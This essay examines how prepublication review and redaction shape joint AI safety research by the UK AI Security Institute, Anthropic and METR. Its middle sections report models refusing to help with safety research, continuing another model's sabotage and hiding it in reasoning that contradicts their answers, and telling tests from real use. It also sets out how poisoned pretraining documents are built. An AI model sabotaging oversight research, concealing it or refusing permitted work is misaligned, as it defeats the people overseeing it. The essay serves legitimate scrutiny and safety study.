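AISI risks having its research mistaken for a company's. A reader who saw only The Decoder's headline might dismiss the result as corporate publicity, or credit Anthropic with work that public employees led and that partly ran on public computers. A reader of the paper could just as easily make the opposite mistake and think AISI ran the 72-model experiment, because the paper lists government addresses and has AISI at both ends of its author list. AISI would need to say in its own announcement which partner ran each main experiment, and on whose computers, for the public to judge a joint result properly.

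## Review before publication and what stays unpublished

Prepublication review is a partner's right or practice of reading a paper before release and asking for changes, delay or removal. It often makes a paper more accurate, but it can also give a company control over what a government body publishes about it. Even a full account of who ran each experiment would leave out who read the paper before release and what changed as a result.

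### From correcting errors to blocking a paper

A company can have good reasons for wanting any of the four kinds of review in the table, but each kind could distort a paper in a different way.

| Kind of review | What the company looks for | Good reason for it | How it could distort a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual checking | Mistakes about its models or methods | It knows its own systems best | It may present objections to the interpretation as corrections |
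| Protection of trade secrets | Details of training, computing or unreleased products | It would otherwise share less | Embarrassing evidence may also be confidential |
| Security review | Details that would help an attacker | Some findings are dangerous | Outsiders can't assess a danger that nobody will describe |
| Power to delay or block | Whether the paper should appear at all, or yet | It may need time to repair a flaw | Researchers may soften a paper to get it released |

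These kinds overlap in practice. For example, the amount of computing used to build a model may be both a trade secret and evidence that readers need to judge a claim about risk. A company may remove the figure in good faith, but readers still lose that evidence.

A company's veto can affect a paper even if the company never uses it. Researchers who know that the company can stop their paper have a reason to choose milder wording before they send the draft, and there would be no record of an objection.

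A company whose staff co-write a paper needs none of these rights, because by scientific convention every author approves the final text. Any of Anthropic's three authors on the poisoning study could have insisted on different wording, and the other ten would have had to persuade them, agree to the change or publish without them. Such disagreements are a normal part of writing a paper, but readers see only the version that everyone accepted, with no redactions to show where something was removed.

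A co-author's influence depends on what the paper would lose if they withdrew. The chain-of-thought paper could have been published without any one of its 41 authors, although it would have had less authority if none of them were from OpenAI. The debate paper rests on a proof that anyone who knew it could have written up. If Anthropic had withdrawn from the poisoning study, the paper would have lost the 72 models that Anthropic's staff trained, and therefore its best-known finding.

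A joint paper may also need permission from both a company and the government, as the authors' employers, even if the two have no agreement with each other about publication. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to get clearance before they publish anything that draws on their official work.

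### What the memoranda leave out

The UK government has published memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intended cooperation, with several developers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months from December 2025. In it, Google DeepMind undertakes to exchange more technical information with AISI and to give it "priority technical access" to frontier models. The partners also plan joint research on safety, security and the resilience of society. The memorandum has no clause on publishing that research, reviewing papers or who owns the results.

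The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not affect existing or future binding agreements. Any enforceable rule about publication would therefore be in another document, possibly one of AISI's access agreements. These probably include confidentiality terms, since a company would be unlikely to share an unreleased model without them, but what they specify about AISI's own findings is unknown.

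The memorandum addresses one conflict of interest. The government and Google DeepMind also planned to explore a "Gemini for Government" service, and the company was to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The memorandum therefore states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for public contracts. It has no similar provision for the conflict that arises when the government tests a company's models and writes papers with its staff.

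The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, signed on 13 February 2025, is even less specific about research and doesn't mention publication or review. Under it, the government and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI, so the collaboration already existed. Like the later agreement with Google DeepMind, the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

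The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* came out on 21 July 2025, days after the chain-of-thought paper. The UK government also has a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere, but none of the three joint papers has a Cohere author.

Even if the memoranda had more detailed terms, these dates would limit how much they could explain about the joint papers. Google DeepMind's memorandum came after all three papers, and OpenAI's came after the only paper with OpenAI authors. Only Anthropic's was in place before the company's staff published with AISI.

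Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement of its partnership with AISI described a new memorandum on safety and security research. If this is a separate document from the wider agreement with the government, its text doesn't seem to be public. It would be the most natural place for rules about joint papers.

Anyone can ask for these documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers AISI because it is part of a government department. Officials can withhold material on grounds such as commercial interests, confidentiality or national security, but they could probably release a clause on publication rights with the sensitive details removed, since the clause would reveal little about how a model works.

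### What the poisoning study withheld

In the poisoning paper's ethics statement, Souly, Rando and colleagues acknowledge that publication might encourage attackers. They consider the added danger limited because the attacks were already in the literature, other researchers had argued that poisoning pretraining data is practical, and their own experiments did not include an attack that survives realistic safety training. They also say they withheld code and data that might help an attacker.

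Their main argument for publishing is that a warning helps defenders more than attackers. Like Anthropic, they point out that the defender acts after the attacker, and that defenders who think an attack is impossible won't look for it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the fine-tuning data because it contains harmful answers to harmful questions, which the team generated using models with disabled safeguards. Even someone with no interest in backdoors could misuse those answers.

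Withholding the code is much less useful for the pretraining experiment and hardly slows an attacker, because the paper explains how to make the poisoned documents. Each one consists of up to 1,000 characters from a public text, then the trigger, then between 400 and 900 random tokens. A programmer could reproduce this quickly.

Without the code, the work is harder to check. The opening text should average about 500 characters, or roughly 125 tokens, and the gibberish about 650 tokens. That makes about 775 tokens per document, but the paper gives an average of 1,680. The most likely reason is that the models split random text into more tokens than the generating software did, and the code would show whether this is right. The main finding wouldn't change, but if the lower count were right, the share of poisoned data in the largest model would be less than half the widely quoted 0.00016%.

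The ethics statement doesn't explain why the paper omits basic training settings for the 72 models. Those settings would be more useful to a competitor than to someone planting documents on the web.

The authors present the decision to publish as their own. They do not mention whether Anthropic or the government reviewed the paper or asked for changes. They had no particular obligation to mention this, since an ethics statement normally deals with the risks of the research itself.

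### AISI's sabotage tests of Claude models

Review matters more for access-based reports, in which AISI may find problems with a product whose maker provided the access. One example is AISI's testing of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Companies increasingly use models for this research, and a model that secretly sabotaged it could make later models less safe.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Alexandra Souly, Robert Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. All five authors were at AISI, and Souly, Kirk and Xander Davies had also worked on the poisoning study. The team confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, citing worries about its direction or about taking part in their own training.

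AISI then expanded the tests and applied them to four newer Claude models, two of them before release. In AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the models worked through 297 scenarios without human help. Other language models searched the records of these runs for sabotage, and people reviewed the results. AISI again found no model that began sabotage on its own. If AISI ran each scenario once and the runs were independent, the true rate in similar situations could still be up to about 1%.

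In a harder version, AISI gave the model the unfinished work of another model that had already begun to sabotage the research. The new model could report the sabotage, correct it or continue it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7.

Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, its private reasoning contradicted what it told the user 65% of the time. The rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%. If those rates apply to all the continued sabotage, Mythos Preview disguised sabotage in about 4.6% of all cases, compared with at most about 0.3% for each of the other two models. AISI does not know why.

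It also warns that all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios apart from real use when asked to, so the results could make the models look safer than they are.

In its post, AISI describes the tests as part of "an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic", but doesn't mention whether the company read the findings in advance or could ask for redactions. The results for Mythos Preview are some evidence that Anthropic didn't remove unfavorable findings, but they can't show whether AISI left out anything worse. AISI could have helped readers judge how much to worry about this by adding a sentence on the terms of review.

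AISI first reported Mythos 5's unsanctioned attacks on 4 August 2026. In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the incident. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) described Anthropic's analysis as independent, and Anthropic described AISI's the same way. The two posts came out on the same day and linked to each other, so the organisations evidently coordinated the release. The analyses could still have been independent, but it would help to know whether either organisation had read the other's draft.

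### What METR tells its readers

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is much more open about these terms. It has stated what Anthropic could change in several of its reports and how the company used that power.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text, which also appeared in Anthropic's system card |
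| 20 October | Anthropic's case that the risk from misaligned models was low | Redact any part or veto publication | No redactions and only minor changes |
| 5 November | How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). METR could assess a model that AISI could not, but under terms that let Anthropic edit the text.

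The October review came with the strongest formal restriction, since Anthropic could have stopped it altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, nonetheless called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They also reported that examples Anthropic left out of the public version of its report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

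By then, Anthropic had announced new terms for later work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, promised a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

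METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. METR could freely share its broad conclusions about risk, but readers could see less than half of the evidence that mattered most to those conclusions. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

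Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but nothing in it was redacted. The November assessment lost most of its best evidence to redaction, probably because its team had seen far more confidential material than the October reviewers, who worked from a single report. The right to publish conclusions is valuable, but it doesn't extend to the reasons behind them.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, because faster competitors would hurt Anthropic's business and many people at the company think faster AI development is dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

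METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to five passages withheld from the public. Anthropic had withheld four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety, and METR gave its own view of each. A reader who trusts METR can use those views to judge whether Anthropic was using confidentiality as an excuse.

Redaction rights haven't prevented METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed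 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Other developers have accepted similar disclosure. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which says in one sentence at the start that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Employees of all four also co-wrote the chain-of-thought paper with AISI. The companies have no obvious reason to refuse AISI a similar sentence.

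### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have measured how common publication restrictions are, because they could read the underlying agreements. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols, the detailed plans for clinical trials, all with industry involvement. Ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those gave the company a right to review or reject manuscripts.

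Kasenda and colleagues could read the terms of the agreement for 268 published trials, and in 197 of them (74%) the published article didn't mention the agreement. So when a paper doesn't mention a partner's rights, that is very weak evidence that the partner had none.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies did not look worse on most standard checks of method, so careful experiments were not enough to remove the difference.

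These ratios are weak evidence of the size of any bias in AISI's work. In the medical studies, a company usually paid for a test of its own product. AISI pays its staff with public money, and its three joint papers don't test a partner's current product. The access-based reports do test a partner's current product, which makes them closer to the medical case, but no company employee is an author and AISI doesn't depend on the product's sales. The Cochrane figures also combine every effect of sponsorship, including the choice of question and comparison, so they don't isolate the effect of a right to review manuscripts.

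The finding about silence applies better to AI, because it concerns what authors tend to disclose. Kasenda and colleagues could compare the agreements with the publications only because the ethics committees had kept the protocols. No independent body seems to hold a similar archive of agreements between AI companies and evaluators, so outsiders can't repeat the study for AI.

### Disclosures that would settle the matter

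In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standards for outside examination of AI companies. They note that companies usually grant access under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Under their proposal, a company could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Evaluators would disclose financial ties, use standard terms of engagement and wait before moving between company and auditing roles. The public might get a redacted report, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators read the full one.

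At least two of the 48 authors had worked on AISI's collaborative studies: Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute on the poisoning study, and Stephen Casper on *Deep Ignorance* while at AISI. The paper states, though, that being an author doesn't mean endorsing every recommendation.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so trusted evaluators should see the material and report their reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for this, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk and researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. METR's November assessment supports Cotra's concern. METR acknowledged that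 much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Full publication isn't realistic for every kind of evidence, but AISI could disclose the terms of review without revealing anything about a model. Each access-based report could state who outside AISI read the draft, whether they could request changes, redact text or veto publication, how they used those powers, and whether anything removed was important to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also recommend telling readers how much an assessment relies on the company's word.

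Joint papers need a slightly different statement, because a co-author can get a sentence removed even without a right to redact it. AISI would need to explain which partner holds the raw results, whether AISI staff have checked them, and whether AISI could publish them if the developer withdrew. For the poisoning study, this would show whether AISI could have reported the results from the 72 models without Anthropic's agreement. The partners could also state whether either organisation asked for changes, without publishing every draft.

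AISI could also publish the standard clauses of its access agreements and let a parliamentary committee read the confidential ones. Readers ought to know if the agreements contain a veto, and if there is none, publishing them would remove much of the suspicion and do little harm.

None of this would reveal a study that was never published. AISI has tested more than 30 models. A public register could list each evaluation when it begins, as clinical trial registers do, and later record whether AISI published the results, gave them only to the company or withheld them for security reasons. AISI could delay the entry for an unreleased model until its launch. Secrecy would be easy to explain if most of the missing reports concerned dangerous capabilities, but much harder to explain if a cluster of them concerned one company's alignment failures.
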